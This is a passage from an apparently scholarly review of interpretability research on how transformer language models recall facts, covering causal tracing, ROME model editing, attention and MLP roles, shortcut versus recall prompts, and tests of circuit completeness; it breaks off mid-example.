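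This result doesn't show which components wrote the information to the stream, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output usually had a negligible effect. They took this to mean that the information builds up over many layers, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time instead.

| Restored values | Position | Probability of the correct token | Share of the loss recovered |
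|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no noise | | 27.0% | |
| Noise, nothing restored | | 8.47% | 0% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Last subject token | 15.0% | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | About 10.1% | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 16.5% | 43% |

The last column divides each gain by the 18.5 points lost to the noise. Even the best window of MLP layers recovers only about a third of the loss, so the result shows where the effects are concentrated but does not fully explain how the model recalls the fact.

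Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers process the subject or only pass information along. They restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer then had almost no effect, while restoring a later one worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed produced no such contrast. The clean state at an early layer is therefore useful mainly because later MLP layers act on it.

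From these results, they proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

### Exceptions and checks with noise

The averages hide considerable variation between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best window of MLP layers for each fact separately, the average probability rose to 23.6 percent, compared with 15.0 percent for the best fixed location. Some of the gain comes from picking the highest of many noisy results, but some facts clearly don't fit the usual pattern.

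For the developer of NTFS, a Microsoft file system, the last letter of the name is decisive, as expected. But for Windows Media Player, another Microsoft product, the decisive token is "Windows". The model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered depends on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". Its prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seems to depend mostly on "Madame", which suggests that the model may be producing a French city because the title is French. In a low-confidence example about a musician, no part of the name is decisive, and the model seems to predict "piano" from the word "performing".

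These exceptions affect how to interpret the average. In three of them, an early word in the name is enough to suggest the answer, so the model can retrieve a fact without first combining the whole name.

Meng and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the details of the noise:

- Adding noise to the token after the subject as well reduced the effects somewhat but left the same pattern. The last subject token therefore doesn't stand out merely because it is the last one with noise.
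- Noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token embeddings also gave a usable trace, as did noise from a uniform distribution, though the effects were smaller.
- Noise with a standard deviation equal to that of the embeddings, a third of the usual amount, was too weak to reveal clear effects.

The pattern was similar in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which range from about 0.3 to 20 billion parameters. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL.

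All these checks used noise, however. None of them replaced the subject with another real one.

### Swapping the subject

Zhang and Nanda made that comparison on GPT-2 XL with their 145 pairs of matched prompts. In one condition they added the usual noise to the subject, and in the other they replaced the subject with the partner prompt's, for example the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. They then restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time.

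Adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, close to the one Meng and colleagues had reported. Swapping subjects produced a much weaker peak. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap, and the gap appeared in both probability and logit difference.

One reason may be that the two methods remove different information. A model that reads "The Colosseum is in" still has the information that the subject is a famous landmark in a European city, so restoring MLP outputs can recover only what distinguishes Paris from Rome. Noise can also remove the more general information, so the measured effect of restoring an MLP layer may include recovering what kind of thing the subject is. If so, both results are correct, but they measure the recovery of different information.

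Zhang and Nanda emphasise another explanation, that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Their evidence comes from the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where the heads that copy the final name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name when the prompt is clean. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the two names exchanged roles and the heads otherwise behaved normally. When they added noise to it instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

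They then restored the heads that normally steer attention away from the repeated name. This recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only 0.49 after noise. The noise must have disrupted something that these heads' clean values couldn't repair. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they ran the test on names, so it doesn't establish that noise disrupts factual recall in the same way.

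Noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. When GPT-J solved short addition and subtraction problems, swapping the numbers produced MLP effects up to four times as concentrated as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Because noise doesn't inflate every result by the same factor, scaling down the original figures wouldn't correct them.

### Changing the metric and the window

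The choice of metric affects which token seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position and summed the effects over all layers. The table gives the total at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens, for windows of five layers.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

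With noise as the intervention and probability as the metric, the combination Meng and colleagues used, the last subject token has a larger effect than the middle tokens together. If the metric is logit difference instead, the middle tokens together have the larger effect. Swapping the subject rather than adding noise raises the ratio of the last subject token's effect to the middle tokens' under both metrics, so it strengthens the evidence for the last subject token while weakening the evidence for the middle layers. A single verdict on whether causal tracing "replicates" would leave out this difference.

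The probability metric probably favours the last token because a partial recovery barely changes it when the correct answer starts out very unlikely. A probability also can't fall below zero, so in the experiment on GPT-2 XL, where the correct token had an average probability of 8.47 percent after noise, restoring a component that works against the answer could lower the average by at most 8.47 percentage points. In the IOI task, this limit caused Zhang and Nanda to miss one of the two heads known to work against the correct name when they combined a swap with the probability metric. They detected both using the logit difference.

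To test the effect of windows, they restored several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, and compared the result with the sum of the effects from restoring each of those layers on its own. The two would agree if each layer contributed independently. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across the other combinations of metric and corruption, the peak was usually at least 20 percent higher. When they restored single layers, they found only a weak peak in the middle of the model or none.

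Part of the gap can arise from the probability scale alone. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 8 percent, and restoring any one of five MLP layers would raise its logit by 0.5 while leaving the other logits unchanged. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 12.5 percent, a gain of about 4.5 points, so the five individual gains add up to about 23 points. Restoring all five together raises the logit by 2.5 and the probability to 51 percent, a gain of 43 points. The window appears almost twice as important as the sum of its parts, although the layers don't interact.

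That can't be the whole explanation, because logit differences usually showed a gap too. Zhang and Nanda suggest two others: restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from passing through the layers inside it, and several layers may together carry out a calculation that none can do alone. In either case, the peak belongs to the whole window, and a label such as "layer 17" gives only its centre.

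They recommend swapping subjects whenever matched prompts are available, using the logit difference, and trying single layers before windows of several layers. They don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues supported their account with a second kind of evidence. If the middle MLP layers store a fact, changing the weights there should change the fact. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a store that returns a value vector v when given a key vector k. The key is the average input to W at the last token of the subject. To choose the value, ROME searches for an output that makes the model give the new object without changing its general description of the subject. It then replaces W with

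W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C describes how the inputs to W vary over ordinary Wikipedia text, and the superscript T turns a column vector into a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edited matrix now returns the new value for the subject. The factor C⁻¹ limits the change for other inputs.

Meng and colleagues applied this edit at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the false object a higher probability than the true one on all the rewriting prompts and on 96.4 percent of the paraphrases. On neighbourhood prompts, it gave the true object the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before the edit. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and they generalized to paraphrases most reliably near the layers that causal tracing had identified.

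Both of those patterns are averages over many facts, so they could match even if tracing a particular fact did not help predict where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for individual facts by tracing and editing 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers, but many of the facts had their largest tracing effects well away from that layer, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

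For each fact, they compared the tracing effect and the rewrite score at several layers. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored five MLP layers around the chosen layer. The rewrite score was the rise in the false object's probability after an edit, divided by the largest possible rise. An edit that raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.91 would score 0.81/0.90, or 0.9.

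At layer 6, the tracing effect and edit success had a slight negative correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. If tracing showed where to edit, the two should rise together. Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. The table gives R², the share of variation explained, for some of their tests.

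| Goal of the edit | Method | Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false object | ROME | Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Insert a false object | ROME | Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Erase the true object | ROME | Rewrite | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Strengthen the true object | ROME | Rewrite | 0.880 | 0.020 | 0.880 |
| Give the true object despite noise on the subject | Fine-tuning, five layers | Rewrite | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

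The first row is limited evidence because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little difference between facts for tracing to predict. The paraphrase score mostly avoids this problem. The choice of layer explains only 28 percent of its variation, and adding the tracing results explains only 2.4 percentage points more.

The last row shows the test most similar to causal tracing, since it also starts with noise on the subject and the goal is to recover the true object. Tracing helped most there, but added only 3.2 points.

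To test whether the facts were spread over so many layers that every edit reached part of them, Hase and colleagues examined 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME, tracing added 0.2 points to the variation explained. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset of questions, and a method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of adding noise.

These results refute the idea that causal tracing can identify the best layer for editing a fact. They also weaken the common argument that a successful edit confirms where the fact was stored. If an edit works almost as well at layers with no sign of the fact, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

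Tracing measures which activations carry useful information while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing tests which weights a researcher can change to get a different answer, so the editing results don't show that the traces are wrong. The two methods can easily favor different layers because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. A strong enough vector for "Milan", written at layer 6, could outweigh the information about "Virginia" that other layers add. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, which is close to the original conjecture about the middle layers.

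The finding about the last subject token also has some support, because ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues point out that nobody had tested this for individual facts in the same way, so the support is weaker than it could be. Their own tests used noise and zeros, so they don't show whether traces based on swapped subjects would predict edit success any better.

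### Other model families

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-style models released between 2019 and 2022. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models and reported four in detail: GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They used 100 CounterFact facts with correct completions and added noise to the subject with three times the standard deviation of the subject embeddings.

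In GPT-2 XL and the LLaMA model, restoring early MLP layers had large effects at the last subject token, as in the earlier work. The later paper uses "early" for much the same region that Meng and colleagues call the middle. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the large effects came from attention in the first few layers. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of a larger one, so these two results are evidence about one model family.

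A second test gave results that conflicted with the first. Choe and colleagues restored the state at the last subject token but kept either the attention or the MLP output at its corrupted value. Blocking the early MLP layers in this way greatly reduced the recovery in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA. In Qwen and DeepSeek, blocking attention hardly reduced it, whether in the early layers or in the layers where attention effects were most concentrated.

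Choe and colleagues concluded that the blocking method had failed to suppress attention properly. They then used a stronger intervention, setting the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. They took the 50 tokens the model ranked highest at that token and counted how many were close in meaning to words that appear with the subject in Wikipedia. By this measure, attention contributed more than MLP layers in the Qwen-based models.

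But both results could be correct if MLP layers or other attention layers can supply the same information. Early attention would then be sufficient to restore the answer but not necessary for it. The third test doesn't settle this, because zeros may disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the fact. The test also counts words associated with the subject, so a model could score well on the Space Needle by producing "tower" and "observation" without "Seattle".

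The claim that Qwen models store facts in attention therefore goes beyond the evidence. Early attention at the last subject token might instead combine the parts of a name so that later layers can retrieve facts about the subject. Meng and colleagues saw a larger role for early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which would fit either account. A safer conclusion is that the pattern in GPT-2 XL doesn't hold for every transformer, at least when researchers corrupt the subject with noise.

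### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer is divided into smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Restoring the whole layer's output can show that the layer matters but not which experts are responsible. Lu and colleagues investigated this in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token, and in Mixtral-8x7B, which has 8 and uses 2.

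For each model, they used half of its 256 selected facts to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test the choice. As in causal tracing, they added noise to the subject, but they restored one layer at a time at the prompt's last token and measured the logit difference. Their results therefore can't confirm or contradict the earlier findings about MLP layers at the last subject token.

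In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 of 48 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on the test facts. Restoring only the contribution of one expert in that layer, number 69, raised it by 0.46, which was 0.40 more than the average for other experts active in the same layer. When Lu and colleagues instead inserted the expert's contribution from a different fact, the logit difference fell slightly, by 0.03.

Most of the gain came from raising the true object's logit rather than lowering the false object's. This partly addresses the concern that CounterFact's false objects are often poor matches. But restoring the expert never made the true object the model's top prediction, and another active expert had a larger effect on more than half of the facts for which the experts could be ranked.

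In Mixtral, by contrast, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but restoring neighbouring layers raised it about as much. Restoring the selected expert raised it by only 0.10, which was 0.18 less than the other active expert in the comparison. Restoring the router's two chosen experts together worked better, raising the logit difference by 0.30 more than restoring randomly chosen pairs. The effect therefore seems to come from the selected pair, not from one specialised expert.

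Lu and colleagues don't attribute the contrast to the number of experts, because the models differ in other ways. They also held the router's choices fixed, so they didn't test what would happen if the model could send the token to different experts after losing one.

Even in Qwen3, the effect of the chosen expert varied with the relation. Restoring the expert raised the logit difference by an average of 1.24 for six facts about which administrative region a place belongs to, but by only 0.02 for seven facts about genre. These groups are too small for firm conclusions about either relation, but clearly an average over CounterFact can combine facts that depend on the same expert to very different degrees.

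## Competing accounts of factual recall and the prompts behind them

Causal tracing locates useful information inside a model, but it doesn't show how the model gets from a subject such as "Space Needle" to the answer "Seattle". Three results, each from a different set of prompts, address this question. According to the first, the model gathers many facts about the subject and then selects the one that matches the relation. According to the second, separate contributions from the subject and the relation add up to the answer. The third is that, for some relations, a linear function can turn the subject's representation into the object's.

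### Gathering facts, then selecting one

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They selected the prompts with the procedure of Meng and colleagues, so the model may have generated part of a prompt. They cut connections inside the model while it processed the clean prompt, and used no corrupted prompts.

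Their main method, attention knockout, stops the last token of the prompt from attending to chosen tokens in several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60 percent. In earlier layers, blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

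To find out what the subject's representation contained by then, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the model's output matrix, as if it came from the final layer. This method, called the logit lens, ranks tokens. For Iron Man, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 highest-ranked tokens appear in Wikipedia text about the subject, much as Choe and colleagues later did.

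At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. The average of the subject's starting vectors gave only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. Zeroing the outputs of early MLP layers at that position, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88 percent in GPT-2 XL, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

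They then examined what each layer adds at the last position. For 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the top token in at least one attention layer's output was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. When attention produced the answer this way, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so attention did more than pass on the most prominent token.

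These results suggest three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many associated facts to the representation at the last subject token.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the right object from the subject's representation.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is least reliable in early layers, so part of the rise in associated words that supports the first step could come from the method. The third step also does not cover almost a third of the prompts, which showed no extraction by attention.

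Their results also suggest that attention heads, and not only MLP layers, hold some of the facts. In 30.2 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head already linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads.

### Separate contributions that add up

An attention head could also extract a fact without responding to the relation. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (*Summing Up the Facts*, 2024) tested this mainly on Pythia-2.8B, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They report 106 handwritten prompts for ten relations, but the subjects they list for each relation add up to 93.

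They wrote their own prompts because existing datasets didn't meet their requirements. Each prompt needed a single right answer, which ruled out "The Eiffel Tower is in", where both "Paris" and "France" fit. They also wanted several facts about the same subject and several subjects for the same relation. To keep induction heads from affecting the results, they tried to avoid answers that a model could copy from the subject's name, but their example subjects for the city relation include the Sydney Opera House.

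A head's output is a weighted sum of what it copies from each token, so Chughtai and colleagues could calculate how much of its direct effect on a logit came from the subject and how much from the relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject contributed at least ten times as much as the relation to its support for the correct answer, and a relation head if the reverse was true. The table shows the pattern for the Colosseum prompt.

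| Component | Main source | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain" |
| Mixed heads | Both | "Italy" in particular, along with other countries |
| MLP layers at the last token | The representation at that position | Many countries, without favouring "Italy" |

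Suppose the subject adds 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 3 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then gets 6, while "Rome" and "Spain" get 3 each, so the sum identifies the answer even though neither contribution does alone. The model's actual ranking fits this pattern, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

The best evidence against strict selection comes from prompts that keep the subject and change the relation. A head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt is about which country he is from. Relation heads depend little on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the most important ones, performance did not fall on average.

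The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest. The relation's tokens may already carry information about the subject by the time a mixed head reads them. Some subject heads also attend more or less to the subject depending on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found similar types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. The researchers did not measure how much each mechanism contributes to correct answers.

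Comparing two closely matched answers, such as Tirana and Brasilia, can't reveal relation heads, because those heads favour both answers equally. Chughtai and colleagues make the same point about IOI, where comparing "Mary" with "John" leaves out the components that establish that the answer should be a name.

### The linear result

For each relation in their set, Hernandez and colleagues tested a linear function of the form

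o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the subject's representation, o is the object's, and the matrix W and vector b stay the same for every subject. For the capital relation, the same W and b should turn Germany into Berlin and France into Paris. They found that such a function works well for some relations but not for others that the model also answers correctly.

This result is compatible with both accounts. When a head's attention weights are fixed, its output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, apart from a rescaling step. Chughtai and colleagues describe heads that act as linear maps of this kind. In the additive account, Ws could represent what the model takes from the subject, and b could represent the relation's contribution, which favours capitals in general. A selecting head could also implement a linear map, provided the relation determines which head attends to the subject.

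The linear result therefore describes how simple the step is but does not identify the components that carry it out. Chughtai and colleagues also doubt that a linear map can separate closely associated facts, such as "France" and "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, because the same heads tend to handle both.

### When the prompt contradicts the fact

The "Redefine" prompts of Ortu and colleagues set factual recall against copying. In one example, a sentence crediting Google with the iPhone comes before an unfinished sentence about who developed it, so a model can either recall "Apple" or copy "Google". GPT-2 small nearly always assigned the higher probability to the copied answer, but Pythia-6.9B assigned it to the true answer in 30 percent of cases.

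In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the logit lens showed the true object, "Apple", most strongly at the subject's tokens. The first MLP layer raised the true object's average logit at the subject's tokens in the prompt's second sentence from 0.9 to 1.93, which fits the idea that MLP layers enrich the subject. The false object was strongest at its own position. At the last position, both logits grew to around 15, and most of the gap between them came from attention layers in the second half of the model.

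A few heads had most of the influence on the outcome. Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and heads 0 and 10 in layer 10 strongly favoured the false object. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 together supplied about 70 percent of the total contribution against it.

All six heads attended mainly to the false object. The two that helped the true answer did so by lowering the logit of "Google", and did not particularly raise that of "Apple". With both removed, the true object won on 0.65 percent of prompts, down from 4.13 percent. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised the share to 50 percent, and the same change to three heads in Pythia also raised its share to 50 percent. Ortu and colleagues chose the factor of five because it worked best of the four they tried.

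The two suppressing heads and three of the four copying heads play the same roles in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The "Redefine" prompts are therefore better evidence of how GPT-2 small controls copying than of how it retrieves a fact. The model can give true answers more often because it copies less, without any improvement in recall.

The choice of false object also affects the result. Ortu and colleagues divided the prompts into ten groups by how similar the true and false objects were. The true object won more often when the two were similar, and for Pythia-6.9B it won almost 45 percent of the time in the most similar group. An average over CounterFact therefore depends partly on how often the dataset pairs similar objects, such as "Apple" and "Google", rather than dissimilar ones, such as "Virginia" and "Milan".

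A prompt's subject matter and wording may also affect which heads seem important. Ortu and colleagues compare their findings with those of Yu and colleagues (2023), who used prompts about capital cities. Yu and colleagues found more heads that promoted the true answer, including some in early layers, but had difficulty getting more true answers by strengthening attention.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesswork

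All these studies assume that a correct answer reflects recall. But a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" might know the fact or might have inferred it from a Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built datasets called PRISM to separate these cases in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. They used seven relations and classified predictions with three criteria:

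1. The prediction must be the right kind of answer, such as a place after "was born in".
2. It must be consistent, which means that it appears among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the fact.
3. It must not depend on a shortcut.

They checked for three shortcuts. The simplest is giving an answer that overlaps with the subject's name. To detect inference from a person's name, they asked the model where the name is common and checked whether its original answer was among the top ten. To detect answers suggested by the wording alone, they replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and repeated the top-ten check.

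Saynova and colleagues also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model was likely to have memorised facts about a subject. The exact-recall prompts have popular subjects and correct, consistent answers with no sign of a shortcut. For the shortcut prompts, they used invented subjects, which the model can't have memorised. GPT-2 XL, for example, consistently gave Japan as the country of the fictional Hirashima Hideyoshi. The guesswork prompts have less popular subjects and answers that the model gave for only one wording of the prompt, such as "Russia" for the origin of the record label Sonar Kollektiv, which is from Berlin. They used ordinary Wikipedia sentences as a comparison.

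The percentages in the table show how much the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer falls when the last token can't attend to the subject or to the rest of the prompt.

| Type of prompt | Where restored MLP outputs matter most | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Last subject token, middle layers | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Shortcut | No position stands out | Little or no fall | 20% |
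| Guesswork | Last token of the prompt, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | Last token of the prompt, late layers | 7% | 50% |

Of the three prompt types, only exact recall produced the familiar peak in causal tracing on its own. An equal mixture of exact recall, shortcuts and guesswork also produced the peak, even though two thirds of the prompts were not exact recall. A peak averaged over CounterFact therefore doesn't show that most of its prompts involve recall.

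The knockout results support part of the account by Geva and colleagues. Exact recall depended even more on the subject than the 60 percent they reported, but less on the relation. Their 60 percent falls between the figures for exact recall and guesswork, as expected if their sample contained both.

The groups differ in more than how the model reaches its answer, which seriously limits the comparison. The exact-recall prompts have well-known subjects and correct answers, while the shortcut prompts have invented names and the guesses can be wrong. A small neural network could identify the type of prompt from tracing results with 72 to 78 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance, but it might have relied on differences in familiarity or confidence, not mechanism. Saynova and colleagues found that even within the same type, prompts with less probable answers gave larger effects at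 the last token.

### How much of CounterFact tests recall

Saynova and colleagues applied the shortcut checks to 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the same number that Geva and colleagues used. The table combines their counts with page views. The last two rows are calculated by subtraction.

| Result of the checks | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Possible shortcut, more than 1,000 page views | 338 |
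| Possible shortcut, fewer page views | 172 |
| No shortcut found, more than 1,000 page views | 478 |
| No shortcut found, fewer page views | 193 |
| No shortcut found, page views unavailable | 28 |

The first two rows give 510 likely shortcuts, and the third gives the 478 likely cases of exact recall. Some of these 478 may be guesses, because the set has only one wording per fact and so can't be used to check whether an answer stays the same across wordings.

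The figure of 510 probably overestimates how many times the model used a shortcut, because a check shows only that a shortcut was available. Of the 205 prompts about people that could be tested for name-based inference, 175 tested positive. But the model might list Italy as a place where a famous Italian's name is common and still know where that person was born.

If the additive account is right, the check for whether the wording alone suggests the answer is also hard to interpret. Relation heads promote typical answers whatever the subject is, so they can put the correct answer in the top ten even after "It" replaces the subject. The model may still need the subject's contribution to choose among those ten. In that case, the check has detected part of normal recall, and it would be misleading to separate recall sharply from shortcuts.

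The set also has clearer problems. In 22 of the 1,209 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the model's answer more probable, and the wording check flagged 18 of these. Eight prompts contain "not", as in "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", where the expected answer is "medicine". These errors come from the step where the model writes part of the prompt. The checks found no prompts where the subject's name contains the answer, so the Virginia State Route 33 problem does not seem to affect this selection.

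### Facts and IOI in the same contexts

Kukreja and colleagues compared factual recall with IOI in models from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each prompt alone and after six kinds of context, using the same kinds for both tasks. The table shows five of these contexts and how much each changes the logit of "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is". The sixth is an unrelated Wikipedia passage of about 100 tokens.

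| Context | Before the fact | Change in "Berlin" | Before the IOI prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 | Mary received the drink. |
| Wrong answer | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 | John received the drink. |
| Similar example | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 | When Alice and Bob went to the cafe, Bob gave a book to Alice. |
| Irrelevant sentence | Computers are useful. | −1.1 | Computers are useful. |
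| Random word | Calculator. | −0.2 | Calculator. |

In this example, the false statement about Munich lowered the logit of "Berlin". Contradictory text can therefore lower the true answer's logit as well as raise a competitor's.

To test for enrichment, Kukreja and colleagues measured whether MLP outputs at the subject favour words associated with that subject over words associated with another subject. The outputs did so in all five models, and adding irrelevant text barely changed this. The same test found no comparable enrichment at the names in IOI prompts, which fits the difference between the tasks, because the answer in IOI depends on a name's role in the sentence. The result may also reflect the choice of names, since "Mary" and "John" don't refer to particular people with known facts.

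MLP layers added associated words at the subject of the question and also at irrelevant tokens, such as "Computers", placed before factual and IOI prompts. This suggests that they enrich many meaningful words, whether or not the task requires it.

Qwen2.5-7B also showed clear enrichment, so MLP layers add words associated with the subject even in the model family where Choe and colleagues emphasised attention. In several models, enrichment was strongest in late layers, whereas Geva and colleagues emphasise early ones. But the early layers still matter, since setting their MLP outputs at the subject to zero lowered the answer's logit by 3.1 to 5.5.

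Irrelevant text seems to interfere after the model has enriched the subject. Kukreja and colleagues found heads that attended to the irrelevant text and gave less support to the right answer. Most of this drop in support came from smaller contributions from the question's own tokens, and the irrelevant words did little to lower the answer's logit directly. The same heads tended to appear on factual and IOI prompts, which shows that the tasks share a source of interference but not that they share a circuit for finding the answer.

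In a further test, they replaced the outputs of attention heads in the middle third of the model with those from the prompt without added text. In four models, this reversed 41 to 90 percent of the drop in the answer's logit. They claim this range for all five models, but it doesn't hold for Qwen2.5-7B. Short irrelevant text raised the answer's logit in that model, so there was no drop to reverse. With long text, the estimated recovery was −6 percent (confidence interval −56 to 17).

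### Prompts that could separate the accounts

The accounts partly agree. Chughtai and colleagues accept that MLP layers enrich the subject, and the linear result is consistent with either account of how the model uses the enriched representation. The remaining disagreement is about how much the relation controls what attention heads take from the subject.

The knockout experiments can't settle whether heads need the relation to select a fact. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to anything outside the subject, the share of prompts with extraction by attention fell from 68.2 to 31.5 percent. This drop would occur if heads need the relation, but also if the knockout removed the relation heads' separate support for the answer.

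A better test would use every combination of several subjects and several relations. The table gives invented contributions to the logit of "Italy" under the two extreme possibilities.

| Prompt | Purely additive | Purely selective |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in the country of | 5 | 5 |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | 3 | 0 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | 2 | 0 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | 0 | 0 |

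Subtracting the second and third rows from the first and adding the fourth gives the part that depends on the combination of subject and relation. This part equals 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0 in the additive case and 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5 in the selective case. A real model would probably fall between the two, since mixed heads respond to both subject and relation. *RAVEL* has several attributes for each entity and could supply many such combinations. Capital-Country prompts can't supply them because they contain only one relation.

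To separate recall from shortcuts, we need subjects for which the two lead to different answers, such as a well-known person with a Korean-sounding name who was born in Germany. If the model consistently answers "Germany", the name can't explain it. Comparing such people with equally well-known people born in Korea would also avoid the mismatch between real and invented subjects in PRISM.

Changing the "Redefine" prompts could show what kind of copying competes with recall. The second sentence repeats "iPhone was developed by" exactly, so an induction head could match the phrase and copy "Google". Other heads may copy a prominent word without a match. When Kukreja and colleagues removed the matching token from controlled prompts, a group of copying heads kept 7 to 26 percent of their support for the copied word, while induction heads kept almost none. Researchers could test how much of the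 competition depends on induction by using a version that mentions Google without repeating the phrase and reporting the logits of "Apple" and "Google" separately.

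## Tests that a proposed circuit must pass

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still misrepresent how the model works. It may omit components that the model uses or include some that do nothing, or it may contain the right components while researchers misunderstand what they do. Researchers have developed stricter tests to catch these errors, but the results depend heavily on the method used to ablate the rest of the model.

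### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria. Faithfulness requires the circuit alone to perform about as well as the full model. Completeness requires the two to still perform similarly when a researcher removes the same components from both. Minimality requires every component in the circuit to affect its performance.

To see how a circuit can be faithful but incomplete, suppose a model has two separate chains of heads, P and Q, that both copy the correct name. Either chain alone produces a logit difference of 4, and the two together produce no more. A researcher who finds only P would get these results:

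| Removed from both | Logit difference of the circuit | Logit difference of the full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 4 | 4 |

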